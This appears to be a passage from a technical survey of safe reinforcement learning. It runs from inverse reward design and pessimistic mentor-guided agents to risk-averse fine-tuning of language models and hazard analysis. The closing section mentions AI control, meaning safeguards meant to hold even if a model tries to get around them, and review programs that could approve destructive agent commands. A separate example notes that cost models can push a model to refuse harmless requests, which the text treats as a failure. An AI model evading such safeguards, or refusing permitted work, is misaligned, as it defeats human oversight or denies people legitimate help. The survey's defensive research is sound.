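Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent should not take its reward function literally. In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers wanted in the environments they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights they wrote and $w$ the weights they would have wanted, Bayes' rule gives

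$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ P(\tilde w\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in their test environment is good by their true standards.

Suppose a robot's test town has a lawn, and crossing it saves 2 units of time. Before seeing the written reward, the robot considers three true values $w$ for crossing the lawn equally likely: −5, 0 and +5. The written reward makes the robot go around the lawn. Suppose the probability that the designers would write such a reward is $1/(1+e^{2+w})$, which is 95 per cent if the true value is −5, 12 per cent if it is 0 and 0.1 per cent if it is +5. Seeing the written reward then raises the probability the robot assigns to −5 from a third to 89 per cent.

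Now a customer lives behind a building site. The test town had no building sites, so the designers would have written the same reward whatever they thought of them, and the robot still considers −5, 0 and +5 equally likely. Going round returns 6, and crossing returns 8 plus the unknown value. A robot that averages over the three values expects 8 from crossing, so it crosses. A risk-averse robot that plans for the worst of them counts crossing as 3, so it goes round, even though nobody listed building sites as a hazard.

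Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on grid maps. The designers' map had grass and dirt, and the new map also had lava. An agent that optimized the literal reward drove over the lava, while the risk-averse planner avoided it.

The method depends on the agent noticing that something is new. If the robot's map records only hard and soft ground, the building site looks like a road, and the robot crosses it without doubt about the reward. The range of values the robot considers also has to include serious harm. If the worst value were −1, crossing would return at least 7, so the robot would cross. The same caution makes the robot avoid a safe new footbridge, because it is as unfamiliar as the building site.

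### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will learn little unless someone can show it what is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines caution with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter start from the observation that designers can't define every bad outcome in a complex environment, and so can't simply program an agent to avoid them all.

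The agent assigns probabilities to a large set of possible worlds. At each step, it selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches $b$, then finds the policy with the best worst case among them. It also samples one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates what the mentor would achieve. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate beats that policy's worst case by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

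Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent is never the one to cause it for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world and $c_E$ is a constant for the event.

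The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, every observation fits both worlds equally well, so the agent can't rule out the twin. The constant $c_E$ is the initial belief in the twin divided by the initial belief in the true world. If $b$ is high enough, the twin is always among the worlds the agent plans for, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is, or even be able to recognise $E$. CVaR cannot do this, because it gives no weight to a disaster that has zero probability in the model.

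The agent must be extremely cautious. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs $b=0.9999999$. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to raise its belief in the true world to 0.5, the guarantee still needs $b=0.999995$. The theorem also assumes that the agent considers both the true world and the twin, and that rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that in general no computer could carry out the calculations.

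Above all, the mentor has to be safe. The theorem limits only what the agent does, and the mentor may still cause $E$. Once a porter acting as mentor has knocked over a ventilator, that event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer covers the robot doing the same. A second toppled ventilator would still be unprecedented, but it is a more complicated event, and its constant would usually be smaller under a prior that favours simple worlds. The mentor does not have to be good at spotting danger, though. Cohen and Hutter note that people might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions but still be very unlikely to perform it themselves. This is a reason to prefer a mentor who takes actions to an overseer who blocks them.

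*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a similar imitator to restrain a reinforcement-learning policy. An ordinary imitator rules out an action only if the demonstrator is known never to take it, whereas a pessimistic one follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do". The paper acknowledges that this may leave no acceptable policy in some situations, so people might have to keep supervising the agent indefinitely.

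### How often must the agent ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity. Their agent never learns how risky an action was. It learns only what the mentor would do when it asks. They assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, let $m(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi_m$ be the mentor's policy. Then for some constant $L$,

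$$\big|m(x,\pi_m(x))-m(x,\pi_m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

By their first theorem, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. With $L=1$ and 10,000 regions, a wrong action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and the average is half that. But an agent that has asked about only a few hundred regions guesses wrong on nearly half of its steps. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000.

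An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, asks the mentor for help at random moments, and updates the weights from the answers. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took that action. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The agent never uses a definition of catastrophe, so the result holds simultaneously for every definition that satisfies local generalisation.

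A useful robot must also earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to reward in MDPs where some mistakes are permanent and the agent gets no second attempt. Without help, this is hopeless. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, the agent can't tell which is which. With a mentor, both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow no faster than about

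$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

That exponent is close to 1 for all but the simplest robots. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the bound allows questions on 3 per cent of steps in one dimension ($n=1$) and on 53 per cent in ten ($n=10$). With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1 per cent only after $10^{44}$ steps. This is an upper bound, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of earlier recordings could improve it a lot, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

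The method also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations. The paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem. A robot that learned to drive in office corridors will ask for help in a hospital corridor only if the hospital corridor looks different to it.

As in Cohen and Hutter's work, the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor. If the porter topples equipment on one trip in five, a robot that does the same counts as having learned successfully. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists.

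For each method, the table lists what designers can leave out of the specification and what someone must supply instead.

| Approach | What need not be listed | What must still be supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | the constraints | the reward, and safe demonstrations in which the expert gives up reward to avoid the hazard |
| Human blocking | a formula for catastrophic actions | an overseer who recognises each danger in time, and many hours of attention |
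| Costs learned from feedback | a formula for the cost | reviewers who see and recognise the harm in recorded runs |
| AutoCost | the shape of the extra cost | a measure of violations and the relevant sensors |
| Adaptive stress testing | the routes to a failure | a definition of failure, a simulator and the probabilities of disturbances |
| Side-effect penalties | the particular side effects | a baseline, a measure of change, its weight, and a state that includes the things at risk |
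| Inverse reward design | the value of unforeseen features | features that show what is new, and a prior that allows for serious harm |
| Pessimism with a mentor | the events to avoid | a safe mentor, a set of models that includes the true world, and impractical amounts of computation |
| Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar | the catastrophes | a safe mentor, a known class of policies and a reliable measure of similarity |

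## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because this is a sequence of decisions, developers can train the model with reinforcement learning and apply much the same risk measures and cost limits as they would to a robot. Recognising danger is harder than it is for a robot, whose designers can measure its distance from an obstacle. No sensor detects whether a paragraph is harmful, so developers usually train a second model to do this.

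### Text as a sequence of decisions

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. Its parts correspond to the delivery robot's as follows.

| Part | Delivery robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, battery charge, load | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | drive forward or turn | the next token |
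| Transition | partly random | certain: the new token joins the text |
| Return | the rewards of one trip | one score for the finished text |
| Hazard | being too close to an obstacle | writing something harmful |

When a language model just generates text, its returns vary only because prompts differ and because it samples tokens from its policy. If it can run commands or search the web, returns can also vary with the results, which become part of the next state.

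The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good text. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model $r$ to predict their choices. It assumes that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))})$, so a reward gap of 2 means an 88 per cent preference.
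3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\nu$ the weight of the penalty.

### Fine-tuning on the worst outcomes

Since RLHF maximises an average, a model can score well overall and still do badly on some prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues maximise the CVaR instead. Their method, RA-RLHF, generates batches of responses to train on. Like Greenberg and colleagues' method, it starts by using the whole batch and gradually narrows to the responses with the lowest returns.

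The experiments applied the method to GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. The model had to complete film reviews with positive sentiment and two sets of online text without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the completions. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, and higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
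|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark, an unlearning method | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks, although the film-review scores varied a lot across the three training runs (standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF). Its text was slightly less fluent. With a larger model, GPT-J, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

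For the tail results in this table, Chaudhary and colleagues selected the nastiest prompts and averaged the scores of the responses. The results show that the model handles bad input better, but not how often it gives a terrible answer to an ordinary question, which is the rare disaster that CVaR is supposed to guard against.

One example also shows how much the results depend on the classifier. Given a film-review prompt that ended with "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", the RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this continuation +0.69 and the RLHF model's −1.50. The RA-RLHF continuation contradicts the prompt, and a bad review harms nobody, but the classifier was built to measure negative sentiment as the hazard.

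#### One model with adjustable caution

RA-RLHF fixes the tail fraction $\alpha$ during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can change it after training. A small network converts $\alpha$ into weights for five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1 per cent to the model's size. They train the model at fractions from 0.1 to 0.9 and test it at fractions in between.

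In one test, a cost model scored responses for harmlessness, and the researchers averaged the worst 20 per cent of the scores. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is smaller than GPT-2.

| Model | Average over the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 |
| Original model, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.2 | 8.58 |
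| Adjustable model set to α = 0.2 | 8.54 |

The adjustable model does almost as well as one trained for the exact fraction of worst responses being tested, while stating the risk level in words achieves much less. But this test gives users little reason to adjust the risk level, because it scores only harmlessness, which extra caution barely reduces. RA-RLHF trained at $\alpha=0.1$ scored 9.14 over the worst 80 per cent of responses, against 9.21 for a model trained for that fraction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing $\alpha$ and that a cost model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

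The objective has a less obvious weakness. It applies CVaR to a reward that already includes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\nu\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a harmful one with reward −1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and $\nu=1$. Ordinary RLHF then produces a policy that gives the harmful answer 11.9 per cent of the time. Under that policy, $G$ is $1-\ln(0.881/0.5)=0.43$ for the good answer and $-1-\ln(0.119/0.5)=0.43$ for the harmful one. The log term raises $G$ for the harmful answer, which has become rarer than under the reference policy, and lowers it for the good answer, which exactly cancels the difference in reward.

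Because $G$ has no spread, its CVaR equals its average at every tail fraction. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because a CVaR never exceeds the average and this policy already has the highest average. The same cancellation occurs with any number of answers. If a policy could take any form, the probability of the harmful answer would therefore stay at 11.9 per cent however cautious the setting. Applying CVaR to the reward alone, at a tail fraction of 10 per cent, and subtracting the penalty separately would reduce that probability to about two in a billion.

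Liu and colleagues measured large differences between tail fractions. Real networks share their parameters among all prompts and rarely reach the ideal policy, so extra weight on bad responses can still change what they learn. The benefit therefore comes from imperfect training and could shrink as training improves.

#### Risk as drift

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, use "risk" differently, to mean the model's drift from its reference policy. Their method, Ra-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. At each token, Ra-DPO compares the probabilities that the model and its reference policy assign to possible next tokens. Ordinary KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, while Ra-DPO applies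 CVaR or entropic risk to that logarithm and sums the results over the response.

Nested risk measures compound from token to token, so the method needs mild settings. Even a tail fraction of 99 per cent at each of 300 tokens can shrink to an overall tail fraction of about 5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on film reviews and on 170,000 dialogues with an assistant. They report less drift than earlier methods, with similar or better accuracy at predicting which response people prefer. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares pairs of responses, the better version of Ra-DPO won 55.7 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 44.7 per cent for DPO and 53.0 per cent for the best earlier token-level method. (The paper names the opponent as a GPT-4 model in one place and a 12-billion-parameter open model in another. The open model is much more plausible, since the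 trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.)

Drift can matter because a model that moves too far from its reference policy may lose abilities. But drift doesn't measure harm, so if the reference policy gives dangerous advice, a model that keeps giving it has low risk by this definition.

### Seeking risk in mathematics

When a program can check the answers, developers may want the model to take more risks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the few solutions it already finds likely. The model then solves more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts, as measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

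Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each on half of its attempts. Both average 50 per cent on a single attempt. If each model gets eight attempts per problem and needs only one success, the first still averages 50 per cent, while the second averages 99.6 per cent.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, encourage this variety with entropic risk and a negative $\beta$. The score then moves from the average towards the best possible return as $|\beta|$ grows. For each problem, their algorithm samples several answers and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight $g_i=e^{|\beta| r_i}$. If $\bar g$ is the average weight of the sampled answers, the algorithm changes the probability of answer $i$ in proportion to

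$$A_i=\frac{g_i-\bar g}{|\beta|\,\bar g}$$

When a problem has 16 answers and each correct one earns a reward of 1, the problem's total influence on training is the sum of the absolute values of $A$.

| Correct answers | Ordinary training | β = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 of 16 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The model therefore learns most from problems it has barely begun to solve. In a simple test with 100 options, Jiang and colleagues started the agent near an option worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Agents stayed there unless $|\beta|$ was at least 4, in which case they found the best option. Very large values slowed learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the method consistently improved pass@k for five language models without lowering their accuracy on a single attempt.

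Risk-seeking suits proof writing because a wrong proof wastes only computing time and a reliable checker can identify a correct one. But an agent that sends emails or edits a database on every attempt can do damage when it fails, and pass@k does not measure that damage. If a learned reward model replaces the checker, exponential weighting will favour the answers that the model overrates most.

### The harm categories as a hazard definition

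In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues proposed a constrained method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, much as Geibel and Wysotzki treated explosions separately from a chemical plant's yield. Labellers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and animal abuse, and mark it safe only if it raises no concern in any of them.

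The cost model $c$ learns from these labels and from comparisons of which of two answers is more harmful. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the training loss, which for a more harmful answer $y_h$ and a less harmful one $y_l$ is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and each $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The comparison term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A safe answer with a cost of 2 adds 2.13 to the loss through its label term, while one with a cost of −2 adds 0.13. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

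The categories define what counts as a hazard. If a model writes a script with an error that deletes a user's files, a list of violence, self-harm and similar topics gives a labeller no basis for marking the script unsafe. People also choose the list and can change it. For example, Liu and colleagues' harm test, which uses related data, covers 19 categories.

The cost model may miss even harms on the list, because it only estimates how labellers would judge an answer. Training against it therefore does not address unlisted harms or the listed ones it misses. The cost model can also score a safe answer as unsafe, and a language model trained against such scores might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

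Missed harms are more serious because training can make them more common. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are harmful and the cost model misses one in twenty of those. If training removes only the harm the cost model detects, about 0.5 per cent of answers remain harmful while the measured rate is zero. If the missed answers also earn high rewards for helpfulness, training will increase their share. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the 14 categories, Safe RLHF clearly lowered the costs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an open language model, but a cost model with the same limitations measured those costs.

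### Limits on more than the average

Safe RLHF's constraint is weaker than it looks, even with a perfect cost model. Geibel and Wysotzki's cost was never negative, and its average was the probability of an error. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 95 per cent of answers have a cost of −2 and 5 per cent have a cost of 30, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. If the cost of each safe answer then fell to −4, the cost of each harmful one could rise to 68 without changing the average.

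*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. One answer in twenty fails that test here, although the model as a whole passes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that tests each trained model on data held back from training and returns it only if it passes. This gives a high-probability guarantee that the model meets the cost limit. But the limit still applies to average cost, so with enough test data the model with 5 per cent harmful answers would pass.

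Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, with the worst answers near $q=1$, their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq\ \ge\ 10$$

The weights $w$ work as they do in a spectral risk measure, so a designer can put all the weight on the tail, as in CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, with seven choices of $w$. They used their cost model to score answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and some of these comparisons ended in ties.

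| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 95–96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
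| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The paper describes RAD as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but the uniform and VaR versions of RAD gave a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF did. The CVaR version gave the largest share and had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its answers were less helpful.

Uniform weights add little because the formula counts only the quantiles where costs fell. Suppose costs fall by 11 for the best 95 per cent of answers and rise by 100 for the worst 5 per cent. The integral is $0.95\times11=10.45$, so the policy passes even though its tail is much worse. Safe RLHF's limit in the same experiment required an average cost of −10, about 10 below the reference policy's. This policy would have failed that limit, because its average falls by only 5.45. Any policy that meets that limit also meets the uniform RAD constraint.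 With all the weight on the worst 5 per cent, the policy would fail the RAD constraint too. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on no quantile with positive weight getting worse, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

Other recent variants apply the trade-off differently, but someone still has to define and label the harm. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, while the paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation.

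### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Harm categories describe the content of answers, but a language model can also contribute to harm through the system around it. For example, a program that reviews an agent's commands before they run might approve a command that deletes backups, block an urgent security fix, raise an alarm after the damage is done, or stop reviewing before the task ends. These failures correspond to the four prompts of STPA, and all of them can occur without the agent writing anything offensive.

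*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts need to adapt STPA for AI because a system's capabilities can be probabilistic and spread across several components, which makes hazards harder to predict. It recommends studying development and deployment as well as the model, as Qi and colleagues did for learned controllers.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the most advanced general-purpose models. The companies that build these models have published safety frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and specify the safeguards they will add at each. Mylius points out that the companies don't detail any structured way of finding hazards. They can therefore set a threshold for a dangerous ability only if someone has already thought of that ability.

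Mylius took his scenario from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, which Korbak and colleagues published in 2025. AI control means designing safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions from the sketch's threat model and looked for their causes. He found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

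The evidence comes from one analyst and one scenario. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, partly to check what they cover.
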